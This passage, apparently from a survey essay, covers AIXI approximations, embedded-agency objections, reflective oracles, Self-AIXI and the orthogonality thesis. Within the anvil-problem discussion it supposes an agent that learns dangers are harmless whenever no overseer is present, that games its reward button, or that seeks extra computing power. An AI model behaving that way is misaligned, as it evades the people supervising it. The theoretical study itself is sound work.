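The agent also did worse when the dispenser always gave a reward than when it gave one 75% of the time. With a reliable dispenser, a single visit without a reward rules out a tile. The agent soon ruled out the nearby tiles, and a planner that looks six steps ahead has trouble finding a route to the distant ones that remain.

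Thompson sampling has a better long-run guarantee than the approximation of AIXI, but it earned less over the length of these maze experiments. It searches slowly because it picks a possible location for the dispenser, walks there, waits for a full horizon and then picks again. If the location is more than six steps away, the planner doesn't look far enough ahead to find the reward. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of ten steps, since planning with one hypothesis takes less computation than planning with all of them.

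Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports similar maze experiments with two other agents, Inq and Mentee. Inq outperformed other asymptotically optimal agents. In a maze with traps, such agents often fell in, while Mentee did better because it had a careful mentor. This agrees with the theorem that an agent that never stops exploring will eventually come to harm. Catt is optimistic that steadily improving approximations of AIXI will eventually lead to artificial general intelligence, but the evidence so far comes from very small worlds. Aslanides and colleagues pointed out that deep neural networks had already reached superhuman performance at Go and many Atari games, though without AIXI's generality.

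### Supplying better questions

Suffix trees can branch only on particular recent bits. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) lets them branch on the answer to any yes-or-no question about the whole history that can be written in a formal logic, such as whether the infection rate in some group is rising. The agent still averages the trees with context tree weighting and plans with Monte Carlo tree search.

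Their main test was a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 links between them. The agent saw only test results. At each step it could do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the population, or quarantine some share of the best-connected people. Each positive test reduced its reward, as did each person in quarantine (by 1 point) and each vaccination (by half a point). Ending the epidemic earned 2 points per person.

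The agent learned sensible policies. When vaccines were weak, it quarantined people almost all the time and ended the outbreak quickly. When vaccines were strong, it mostly vaccinated and used quarantine at well-chosen moments. It did better than U-Tree and another tree-based method, which could use the same questions but did not improve with practice.

These results depended heavily on the choice of questions. Yang-Zhao and colleagues wrote one procedure that generated 1,489 candidate questions, far too many to use at once, and a second that kept those most useful for predicting rewards. When they replaced the second procedure with random forest, a standard method, the agent's rewards declined with training. The mixture and the planner were the same, so the added engineering made the difference between success and failure.

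The successful version still made a mistake that also came from its questions. Vaccinating the same person more than twice has no further effect, but the agent kept paying for it. None of its questions isolated how often someone had already been vaccinated, so no tree could represent the rule. AIXI's mixture contains a program for this rule from the start. Yang-Zhao and colleagues expect better expert knowledge to fix the problem. They consider their results strong evidence that AIXI can lead to useful agents, but the results are evidence only that its method of averaging and planning is useful when someone provides suitable hypotheses.

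*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) builds this outside help into the design of its agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, which accepts new knowledge while it runs, for example from a human partner, and turns it into new candidate models. The agent's value is guaranteed only relative to the best available sequence of models, so the guarantee is weak if those models are poor. In experiments that again included epidemic control, the agent adapted quickly when it received useful knowledge.

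### Predicting rewards without planning

Kim and Lee built a working version of AIQI, called AIQI-CTW, which uses context tree weighting to predict the reward from each action. It adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps and rounds the total to one of 9 or 13 levels. Because it doesn't simulate futures, it chooses actions much faster than MC-AIXI-CTW.

Kim and Lee compared MC-AIXI-CTW and AIQI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, running each agent eight times on each task. Given the same running time, AIQI-CTW earned more reward on all three. But the comparison favoured a fast agent. To keep running times manageable, Kim and Lee stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 steps and let AIQI-CTW continue for 100,000. They also cut the simulations per action on the grid to 40, while Veness and colleagues had used 500. On Kuhn poker, MC-AIXI-CTW had originally needed 5 million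 steps to play nearly perfectly. Kim and Lee acknowledge that it can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

The two designs accept the same rewards but would respond differently if someone changed the goal halfway through. AIQI-CTW learns only how much reward its actions bring, so it would have to relearn its predictions. An agent that predicts observations separately from rewards could keep what it knows about the world and plan for the new goal. The knowledge-seeking agents in the mazes use the same models as the reward seeker to plan for a different goal.

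## What goes wrong when AIXI is placed inside the world it models?

The agents in these experiments played in simulated mazes and card games, where no move could damage the computer they ran on. The computer running a robot in a real room is itself an object in that room, so an accident could break it, or a person could open it and change the program. AIXI's definition does not account for either possibility.

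### The Cartesian assumption

Researchers call AIXI a Cartesian agent because it stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. The name comes from René Descartes, who held that the mind is a different substance from the body. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect to be part of the game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Cartesian agents with embedded ones, which are smaller than their environment, are made of the same kind of parts as it, and can reason about themselves.

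In AIXI's formula, programs take the agent's actions as given from an input tape and have to reproduce only the percepts. Suppose the agent has pressed button A a thousand times in a row. A program that explains this habit gains no weight for doing so, and any bits the explanation adds to the program reduce its weight.

The planner also assumes that it will always choose actions by maximising expected value, since nothing in the environment can replace a later "max" in the formula with a different rule. The environment can respond to the agent's action but not to how the agent chose it. Finally, no program in the mixture contains AIXI's own computation, because all the programs are computable and AIXI is not.

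These are features of a definition, so AIXI remains definable despite the objections below. Most of the objections concern whether a physical machine that followed the formula would do as well as the theorems imply. No ordinary computer can follow it exactly, so the objections apply either to imaginary hardware or to approximations.

### The anvil problem

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, imagines that someone with unlimited computing power builds AIXI, puts it in a robot and rewards it for scientific discoveries. In this scenario, the robot drops an anvil on its own computer to see what happens.

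Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that AIXI would not see the danger. For any program that fits everything AIXI has observed and stops when the anvil lands, a shorter one will fit the same observations and then carry on much as before, because an instruction to stop takes extra bits and AIXI has never experienced a stop. Bensinger compares this to a person who keeps getting burned and cut while making toast, and who has good reason to expect another injury next time but hardly any reason to expect the universe to end.

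AIXI can in some sense represent its own end, because its mixture includes programs that stop producing percepts, and it treats that outcome as zero reward for ever. Martin and colleagues note that an agent therefore doesn't need an explicit concept of death to reason about it effectively. One of three AIXI specialists who commented anonymously on Bensinger's drafts saw no real difference between receiving no more percepts and receiving one fixed percept for ever, such as a black image with the worst possible reward. AIXI's mixture contains many programs that predict such a fixed percept.

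The argument about program length is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the shortest program that fits AIXI's experience simulates the room and reads the percepts off the wires from a particular camera and reward sensor. If an anvil crushes the camera in the simulation, the picture cuts out without any extra instruction. A program that kept outputting clear pictures after that would need more bits.

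But the same program is wrong about the computer. It takes each action from the input tape and applies it to the wire that drives the robot's arm, so in the simulation the arm keeps responding to the actions after the anvil has crushed the computer. Paul Christiano, in *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011), points out that an agent with such a model doesn't care about its hardware. It would protect its camera and its arm, but not the computer that connects them.

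AIXI may also learn too late about dangers that it can represent. Suppose its work has a value of 0.9. Dropping the anvil on its camera would teach it something that raises this value to 0.91 if the camera survives, but would reduce the value to 0 if the camera breaks. Dropping the anvil is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is below about 1.1 per cent. The agent therefore drops it if the disastrous hypothesis takes 7 more bits to encode than the harmless one, which makes the probability of disaster about 0.8 per cent, but not if it takes 6 more bits, which makes the probability about 1.5 per cent.

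The specialist replied that any learner, including a human, can make this kind of mistake. A reader of Bensinger's dialogue added that their own children would have been maimed or killed long ago without parental supervision. Pain from small injuries also helps children learn to avoid fatal ones. Designers could similarly give AIXI low rewards whenever it approached something dangerous.

Bensinger doubts that such training would be enough. AIXI might learn that walking towards a cliff brings small punishments and still suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom. It might also notice that a person's hand moves towards a button before each punishment, and conclude that the cliff is harmless when nobody is there. The specialist was more hopeful, because AIXI explores only when it expects more reward from doing so, but accepted that keeping long-term control this way might be very hard.

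### When the arm disobeys

In a comment on Bensinger's dialogue, Cole Wyeth reports that Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. AIXI would see its own arm through its camera and so form a model of its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces its actions. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about this for some time before realising they had different ideas of what AIXI does after a history containing actions it would not have chosen.

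Suppose engineers warm a chip in the agent's computer, and while the chip is warm, the computer sends "left" to the arm whenever AIXI's formula gives "right". On the usual definition, the history records the action as "left", which matches the camera's view of the arm moving left, so AIXI has no discrepancy to explain. Wyeth compares this to a careless friend who plays a game for a while and then hands over the controller, because the friend's bad moves are not evidence about the rules of the game.

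Wyeth's alternative agent ignores the recorded actions. It uses its percepts to work out what AIXI would have chosen at each past step, and treats those choices as its actions. The history now contains "right" while the camera shows "left", which rules out every program in which the arm always moves as chosen. In some of the remaining programs, a warm chip makes the arm move differently. If these programs describe the physics of the computer, they also predict that an anvil would permanently stop the arm from moving as chosen.

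Wyeth proved that this agent handles any computable interference as well as AIXI would handle an environment with the same interference built into its rules. The step from harmless tampering to the anvil rests on an informal argument, which requires engineers to run the harmless experiments before the agent is free to hurt itself. The agent still can't represent that a computer produces its choices. It can only represent a world that sometimes overrides them, but this may be enough to make it protect the computer.

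The result is less secure for approximations, whose choices improve with more computing time. When such an agent recalculates its past choices, it may reach different answers and mistake its earlier errors for interference. Wyeth suggests that the agent might then seek more computing power to reduce this apparent interference, but has not been able to prove it.

### Changes to its own code

The specialist argued that AIXI can cope with many changes to its machinery. Suppose its chip is altered so that, after step 718, one action has the effect that another used to have. This is equivalent to a computable environment whose rules change at step 718, so AIXI can learn about it as it learns about anything else. If the change follows no computable pattern, no computable agent could fully learn it either.

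AIXI's formula doesn't account for the benefit of upgrades that improve planning. Suppose an approximation of AIXI could add memory that would let it plan better, but would get no reward for one step while doing so. If it plans with AIXI's formula, it assumes that it will take the best action at every later step, with or without the upgrade. It would therefore count the lost reward but no improvement in its later choices. For the same reason, it would assign no value to protecting its memory from errors that would make it plan worse.

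AIXI could still learn from experience that rewards tend to rise after upgrades. Designers could encourage this by rewarding it for improving itself, but Bensinger objects that it would then learn only which changes make people press the reward button, not why they were useful. Its designers would therefore have to be able to recognise good upgrades themselves.

This problem arises for computable agents, which could always benefit from more computing power. It is not a defect in AIXI, which already makes the best choice by its own standard and would gain nothing from a better planner. Wyeth accepts that AIXI is not a model of self-improving AI.

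### Other parties reading its code

Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed a game that AIXItl cannot win. It takes place in a small simulated world with two robots, Rob and Omega. Rob carries cargo worth $1 and Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's only if it can see that Rob is committed to the exchange. It checks the first eight registers of Rob's memory for a simple program that will drop Rob's cargo on the next turn and do nothing else.

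A short fixed program can win the $100. AIXItl can't, however long it practises, because its actions control only one register, which holds its output, and Omega also inspects the registers that hold its code. Soares gives a more realistic version in which the other party measures heat:

| Rob's choice | Omega's choice | Rob's payoff | Omega's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
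| Exploit | Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Either | Defect | 1 | 1 |

To work out how to exploit Omega, Rob must run a long computation, which warms its processor. A cautious Omega therefore defects whenever Rob heats up. AIXItl runs through a huge list of programs before every action, so it heats up even if it means to cooperate. It gets 1, while an agent that could stop thinking for a moment would get 2.

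In both games, something other than the agent's action affects its reward, which AIXI's definition does not allow. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) notes that, in AIXI's framework, the environment's response depends on the past and the chosen action, but not on the agent's policy. Nobody can therefore exploit an understanding of how AIXI makes decisions, whereas others can study an embedded agent like any other object and exploit what they learn.

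Wyeth replies that no code implements AIXI, so nobody could read it, and the objection applies only to approximations. Wyeth also thinks such situations are very rare and that people would do no better in them. For example, if a doctor agreed to treat a patient only when a brain scan showed a certain pattern, most patients could not produce the pattern at will. An approximation could also keep its code secret, or treat some of its own computations as actions it can choose.

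One reader of Soares's argument described such a design, in which AIXItl's action would be a complete program for the robot to run, followed by an instruction to restore AIXItl from a backup. Soares had already noted that an AIXItl outside the simulated world could write a winning program for Rob. The failure therefore comes from where AIXItl runs and what its actions control. AIXItl is still computable, and Hutter's theorem about its ratings still holds, but it does not guarantee that a physical copy will do as well as a much simpler program.

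### Seeing its actions as caused by physics

Christiano argues that AIXI might come to doubt that its choices have any effect. Suppose it runs on a computer in an indestructible box, with one wire for percepts and one for actions, in a universe that a short program can simulate. One program in its mixture simulates the universe and sets the voltage on the action wire to whatever AIXI chooses. Another simulates the universe, including the computer in the box, and ignores the choices AIXI gives it as input. Both predict the same percepts, because the simulated computer makes the same choices as the real one.

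The program that ignores the input tape doesn't have to specify where AIXI's choices enter the world. If specifying this takes 10,000 bits, the program has about 10^3,010 times the weight of the one that reads the tape. It predicts the same rewards whatever AIXI does, so it doesn't affect which action AIXI prefers. AIXI's choice may then depend on stranger programs of intermediate length. One of them might ignore AIXI's actions except for a particular string of bits, which brings a huge reward. AIXI would try that string, then another, and its behaviour would become erratic.

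A reader replied that for every program that rewards a string there is another that punishes it, so their effects should cancel. Christiano thinks they are extremely unlikely to cancel exactly. Wyeth's main reply is that a program doesn't need to explain the actions, so copying them from the input tape is simpler than deriving them from physics. This answers only part of the argument, because a program that simulates the whole universe already simulates the computer.

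For AIXI itself, uncomputability is a better reply. A program that ignores the input tape must compute AIXI's actions, which no program can do in general. Christiano answers that people can't calculate their own behaviour either, but still accept that physics determines it. However, AIXI discards any program that gets a percept wrong, so this program must correctly predict every action that leaves a visible trace. It could store corrections, but they would make it longer, and if it needed one extra bit per step, it would lose its 10,000-bit advantage after 10,000 steps.

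This reply does not apply to approximations of AIXI, because they are computable and a program can therefore simulate them exactly. Christiano suggests that an approximation might still escape the problem, because it would rarely have the computing power to run a full simulation of itself but could easily check that its arm moves as it chooses. This difference would shrink if it could watch its own hardware at work. Whether an approximation would behave erratically therefore depends on how it searches for programs, and Christiano's argument doesn't settle the question for any particular design.

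### Other agents as powerful as itself

The last objection applies even to agents that exist only as definitions. One can define a game between two AIXIs without specifying their hardware. Each is then part of the other's environment, so neither environment need be computable. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that the theorems about AIXI do not apply here, because they require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses. They also describe the regress behind the problem, in which each agent must predict an agent that is predicting it.

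Two AIXIs can still play well together. Suppose two exact copies play a prisoner's dilemma for many rounds. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Under classical game theory, both should defect, because neither player's choice affects the other's. But the copies have identical histories, so they always make the same move. To each, the other player appears to copy its moves, and a very short program can represent this.

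Suppose both copies have defected so far, and each considers only two hypotheses: that the other imitates its moves, and that the other always defects. With 99 rounds left, cooperating is worth trying if the imitation hypothesis has a probability above 1 per cent. Both copies make this calculation at the same moment, so both cooperate and both see the imitation hypothesis confirmed. They reach a good result even though each has a false model of what causes the other's moves.

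This shortcut is unavailable if the two agents have different goals or priors. A computable program may still predict the other agent well for a long time, but no theorem guarantees that AIXI's predictions will converge to the truth. Existing programs face the same difficulty. If two copies of MC-AIXI-CTW with different goals played each other, each would predict the other using suffix trees that use only the last few moves, while its opponent kept learning from the whole game.

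### Roughly right but informal

Wyeth first published these replies as rebuttals of nearly every criticism of AIXI, but has since called that a drastic overstatement. Wyeth now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough. This fairly describes the arguments about the anvil and about physics, which depend on the lengths of programs that nobody has written down. Soares's game is more precise, because anyone can run it and check which register AIXItl controls. Wyeth thinks researchers should work out exactly where AIXI fails instead of abandoning it, and expects a small modification to overcome or at least patch the problems of embedding.

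## Can an AIXI-like agent include itself in its model of the world?

AIXI can't include itself in its model of the world, because every hypothesis in its mixture is a program and no program can generate AIXI's choices. Allowing more powerful hypotheses doesn't solve this by itself, because an agent that plans with them is usually harder to compute than the hypotheses themselves. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) object in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that a real agent can't be more powerful than the world that contains it.

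Some researchers have responded by letting the agent predict its own actions and asking how much harm the mismatch does. Others look for a set of hypotheses that can describe the agent that uses them.

### Treating actions as data

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter analyse joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, including the agent's actions. Its programs have no input tape, and each one prints a sequence of actions and percepts, so it has to predict what the agent will do as well as what the agent will see. Researchers had usually assumed that this design fails, but had not proved it.

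Joint AIXI judges an action by adding it to the history and predicting what comes next. If program ν_i has a starting weight w_i, its weight after history h and a possible action a is

$$w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)},$$

where ξ_U is Solomonoff's mixture. In AIXI an action alone never changes the weights, but here a program gains weight if it expected the action.

Suppose joint AIXI has two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, the agent presses button A nine times in ten and both buttons give a reward of 1. Under the second, it presses button B nine times in ten and neither button gives a reward. AIXI would value both buttons at 0.5. For joint AIXI, pressing A is evidence for the first hypothesis, so it values A at 0.9 and B at 0.1. It presses A, although the choice of button doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis. Philosophers call this evidential decision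 theory, which chooses the action with the highest expected value given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects.

Predicting its own actions can also make the agent worse at learning. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that returns the agent's latest bit as its reward. AIXI learns this rule whatever it does, because its mixture contains a short program that copies the input tape and is always correct. Joint AIXI, which also predicts its own actions, may fail to learn it. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the correct copy keeps dropping below a fixed level less than 1. If it drops to 0.9 a hundred times, the whole run of correct copies gets a probability of at most 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. As the drops continue, that probability tends to zero.

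The missing probability goes mainly to programs that stop printing rather than to the wrong bit. Suppose the right bit has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.0006, with the rest lost. Normalisation divides both by their sum, which raises the right bit's probability to 0.999. Wyeth and Hutter show that normalised joint AIXI eventually predicts every deterministic environment in AIXI's class correctly, whatever the actions, provided the percepts never stop. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

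Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions. In the copying environment, the best policy is to output 1 forever. That makes the whole history computable, so an agent that settled on this policy would come to predict its rewards correctly, but no theorem guarantees that joint AIXI would settle on it.

The rewards can still be anything that AIXI accepts. But the goal now affects learning in a new way, because the actions the agent chooses in pursuit of it are part of the data. Two joint AIXIs with different goals may feed different actions into the same predictor, so one may learn the environment while the other does not.

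### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists had already studied agents that must model others as capable as themselves. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered Bayesian players in a repeated game, each of whom assigns positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition they called a grain of truth. They proved that such players end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The condition is hard to meet with a large set of strategies, because the set must also contain the best responses of players who expect the others to use strategies from it.

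*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most of the strategies in the set cooperate until a certain step, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever. One has no such step and defects only after the other player does. A player who believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies has a best response that is also in the set. If the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may lie outside it.

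Several impossibility theorems suggested that no large set would work. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), finding the first non-trivial set that did took 22 years.

### An oracle for questions about itself

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) solved this problem in *Reflective Oracles*. They wanted a game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the environment. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does program T, given input x, print 1 with a probability greater than p?" The programs can toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle has to answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

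Random answers let a predictor avoid a paradox that an ordinary predictor cannot. The paradox arises when a program queries the predictor about whether the program will print 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

| Oracle's chance of answering yes | Program's chance of printing 1 | Answer the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes |
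| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | No |
| 1 | 0 | No |

Only an even chance is consistent. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle is consistent for all programs at once.

The oracle also handles programs that may never finish. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs for ever. The oracle must answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5, but has some freedom in between. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, the answers switch from yes to no at a single point, say 0.4. The program then counts as printing 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Another program can find the switching point by repeatedly halving the range of p, and ten questions locate it to within about a thousandth.

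Ties between actions are no longer a problem either. To compare actions A and B, the agent constructs a program that prints 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(A) - V(B) + 1}{2}$$

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. If A is worth 0.62 and B 0.60, the probability is 0.51, so the answer is yes and the agent takes A. If the two are worth exactly the same, the oracle may give either answer, and either action is optimal.

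Leike and colleagues built a mixture of all environments that can be generated by programs with access to a given reflective oracle. They proved that a program with the same oracle can compute the mixture and follow an optimal policy for it. The mixture therefore includes worlds containing other agents that plan with the same mixture, which solves the grain-of-truth problem.

### Finding the oracle by trial and error

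The original existence proof gave no method for constructing a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues found one that is limit computable, using a staged search. At stage k, the search fills in a table that gives each of the first k questions a probability of yes, rounded to a multiple of 2^−k. It then runs the programs those questions are about for k steps and checks for contradictions. At stage 3, for example, each of three questions can take nine values, which makes 729 possible tables. If a table passes, the search tries to extend it, and if no extension passes, the search goes back and tries another table.

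A reflective oracle exists, so at least one path through these tables never ends. Each stage offers finitely many choices, so the search can revise its choice there only finitely many times before that choice becomes permanent. The tables therefore settle on a reflective oracle.

An agent that uses this oracle is also limit computable, and its choices are exactly optimal for its own mixture. For AIXI, researchers have shown limit computability only for policies within a fixed margin of optimal. The reflective agent can be both limit computable and exactly optimal because it may randomise when actions tie. Leike and colleagues proved that the oracle can't solve the halting problem, since its random answers hide too much information.

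### What equally powerful agents learn about each other

Wyeth and colleagues proved that Bayesian players who share a reflective oracle and know the rules of a repeated game come to play almost as they would in a near-equilibrium. They state that the 2016 paper did not correctly formulate or prove this result.

The result is surprising for games such as matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium of a single round, both players choose at random. A Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless both sides have exactly the same expected value. The oracle can produce such ties through how it distributes the probability of programs that never finish.

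If the players don't know what game they are in, a bad prior can still keep them playing badly. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The second player wins when the coins differ, so it wins a third of the rounds, although it could win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads. If both players have dogmatic priors that lead them to expect zero reward forever after any deviation, they continue like this permanently. Each has a grain of truth, meaning that the real game is among its hypotheses, but neither explores enough to identify it.

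Agents that use Thompson sampling with the same mixture do approach equilibrium in unknown games. Kim and Lee prove a similar result for AIQI. AIQI predicts rewards that depend on its own later choices, so it too needs a grain of truth about itself, which a reflective oracle can provide.

The designer can still choose the goal freely under conditions much like those for AIXI, except that programs must be able to compute the discount weights and their sums, and the rewards must be computable with the oracle's help. The condition on rewards matters because of a theorem that Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001. If every payoff in a game like matching pennies is shifted by a tiny random real number, exact ties almost never occur, and the players almost surely fail to learn to predict each other. Such payoffs are almost never computable, so the theorem doesn't contradict the new result.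 The restriction doesn't exclude any goal that a designer can write as a program.

The assumption that all agents use the same oracle is harder to accept. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can disagree about programs that never finish. Wyeth and colleagues don't see how to justify a shared oracle for separate agents such as people, though they speculate that it might suit those who share a culture. They find it more reasonable for a single agent to use one oracle to model both itself and its environment.

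### Predicting one's own policy

The mixture that Leike and colleagues use can include an exact copy of the agent as an opponent, but it still takes the agent's own actions as input and does not predict them. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts them with a separate mixture. It has the usual mixture of environments, ξ, and a mixture of policies, ζ, which represents its uncertainty about what it will do. After history h it chooses

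$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} V_\xi^\zeta(ha),$$

the action with the highest value if ζ's predictions determine all later actions. AIXI's formula has a "max" at every future step, and this one has a "max" only at the present step. Learning algorithms that search ahead often train a second model to imitate the results and guide later searches. Wyeth and colleagues describe Self-AIXI as an extreme case of this, in which self-prediction replaces the search entirely.

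Self-AIXI can choose worse actions if it predicts its own behaviour poorly. Suppose a two-step project gives a reward of 1 if the agent starts and then finishes it, while resting gives 0.4 in total. If Self-AIXI thinks it would finish with probability 0.2, the expected reward from starting is only 0.2, so it rests. But if it did start, it would finish, because finishing would then give 1 and stopping would give nothing. AIXI would start, since it assumes that it will choose well later.

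The agent would correct this mistake if it saw itself finish projects. Suppose its estimate carries as much weight as if it had finished one of five projects. Completing two more would raise the estimate to 3/7, about 0.43, and the agent would then choose to start projects, but it would need some other reason to start those two.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's, but their argument relied on two unproven assumptions. The first was that Self-AIXI's mixture of policies includes its own policy, though they did not provide such a mixture. The second was that the agent is "reasonable off-policy", a technical condition on situations that its own policy does not lead to. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to provide the mixture. They note that nobody has shown that any combination of policies and environments meets the second condition.

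Kim and Lee avoid that condition by making the agent take a random action with a small fixed probability τ. They prove that, given a grain of truth, the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value eventually becomes small. The steps of their proof give this gap a long-run limit of 2τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With one random action in 10,000 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 0.02.

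Self-AIXI can be given the same rewards as AIXI, but it learns its model of itself from its past behaviour. If someone stopped rewarding it for resting and began rewarding it for finishing projects, it would at first expect to go on resting, and so would undervalue starting a project. AIXI would also have to learn the new rewards, but its plans would not depend on its old habits.

### An agent made of bits on a tape

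Self-AIXI models the agent and the environment separately, with a mixture for each. In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed several degrees of embedding the agent in its environment that go further. In the most extreme, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. The machine's rules determine how those bits change, and they may be overwritten.

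*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* accepts that this model seems to capture every problem of embedding, but doubts that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. The model also complicates the choice of a goal. Because it has no separate channel for reward, a goal has to be a way of scoring what happens on the tape. A designer can choose any such score, but scoring paperclips would again require identifying them inside an arbitrary program.

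### Universes that contain the agent

Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, a framework by Meulemans and colleagues, combines joint prediction with reflective oracles. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. The agent predicts its own actions and its percepts from the same mixture, so what it learns about itself can change its beliefs about others. With reflective oracles, the mixture includes every computable universe and satisfies the grain-of-truth condition. Unlike in joint AIXI, the agent's actions therefore don't come from outside its hypotheses.

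A prior that favours short programs gives more weight to universes whose agents resemble each other. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe. Two unrelated agents of that size take 2,000 bits, but two copies of one agent take perhaps 1,010, since the program can describe it once and run it twice. The universe with the copies then starts with 2^990 times the weight of the other, if they are otherwise equally complex. If the agents have the same design but different goals, and the second goal takes 20 bits, the pair takes only about 1,030 bits, so the prior also favours agents that reason in the same way but want different things over unrelated agents.

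Meulemans and colleagues use the twin prisoner's dilemma to show how this affects behaviour. A single round has the same payoffs as before: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. An agent that treats the other's move as independent of its own always expects exactly 1 more from defecting. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its twin will do. If it expects the twin to make the same move with probability s, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s, so it cooperates if s is above 3/4.

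Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium, in which every agent responds optimally given the agents' actual similarity. Their convergence theorem, which assumes a grain of truth, gives only a weaker version, the subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally, or nearly so, given its own beliefs about that similarity. These beliefs may be wrong about actions that no agent takes. An agent in a repeated game might cooperate forever because it believes its partner would defect whenever it did, and never find out whether this is true.

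These agents still maximise reward, so one can still choose the goal freely. But the goal and the prior no longer determine which action is best. In the example of the generous and mean worlds, an evidential agent strictly prefers button A, while a causal agent with the same goal and beliefs is indifferent. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning is rational for embedded agents, whereas causal decision theorists hold that agents should ignore evidence about things they cannot influence. Anyone who claims that an optimal embedded agent exists for a goal therefore has to say which decision theory defines "optimal".

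### Computation without limits

None of these constructions realistically limits the agent's computing power, so none produces an embedded agent in the full sense of *Embedded Agency*, which requires the agent's models to fit inside its world. An agent with a reflective oracle considers infinitely many universes and gets the answer to any question about them without using any computing power. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach to embedding, but they call the lack of a realistic computing limit a serious limitation, and its main one, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own intelligence.

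A real program can stop the search for the oracle at any stage and use the current answers, but there is no guarantee of how good those answers are. The number of possible tables also grows very quickly. At stage 10 there are 1,025^10, or about 10^30, and each covers only ten questions.

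## Does AIXI show that intelligence is compatible with any goal?

The argument from AIXI to the orthogonality thesis has two premises:

1. For every goal of a very broad kind, a formula defines an agent that pursues it as well as any agent could, judged by a given prior.
2. These formulas differ only in the goal. All the agents predict and plan in the same way, so if intelligence is skill at prediction and planning, they are all equally intelligent.

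It follows that no law covering all possible minds makes a highly intelligent agent adopt a particular goal or give one up.

Yudkowsky calls such formulas "constructive specifications of orthogonal agents", meaning that they define specific agents rather than just showing that some must exist. One agent with a different goal is enough to refute the inevitablist view that intelligence must lead to particular goals, but the orthogonality thesis needs many examples because it covers more or less every goal. AIXI provides them because its formula can be used with different goals, although goals other than reward require the modified formulas of Dewey and Mennen.

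Armstrong offers another example, which doesn't need a universal prior. In it, a computer outside the universe has unlimited computing power and a good model of physics, so it can work out the consequences of any action. An agent inside the universe has some measurable goal and always does what the computer recommends. Together they make an ultimate agent for that goal, and the computer would predict the future in the same way for any other goal.

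Bennett's *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* disputes the second premise. AIXI's performance depends on the universal machine that defines its prior. Bennett regards this machine as a form of embodiment, and argues that embodiment always favours some goals. The dogmatic prior supports part of this argument, since it ruins an agent that wants a high reward signal but not one that wants a low signal. However, the orthogonality thesis requires only a capable agent for each goal, not one machine that suits every goal equally. A prior that gives most of its weight to the true environment provides such an agent.

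### Is an agent that can't judge its goal intelligent?

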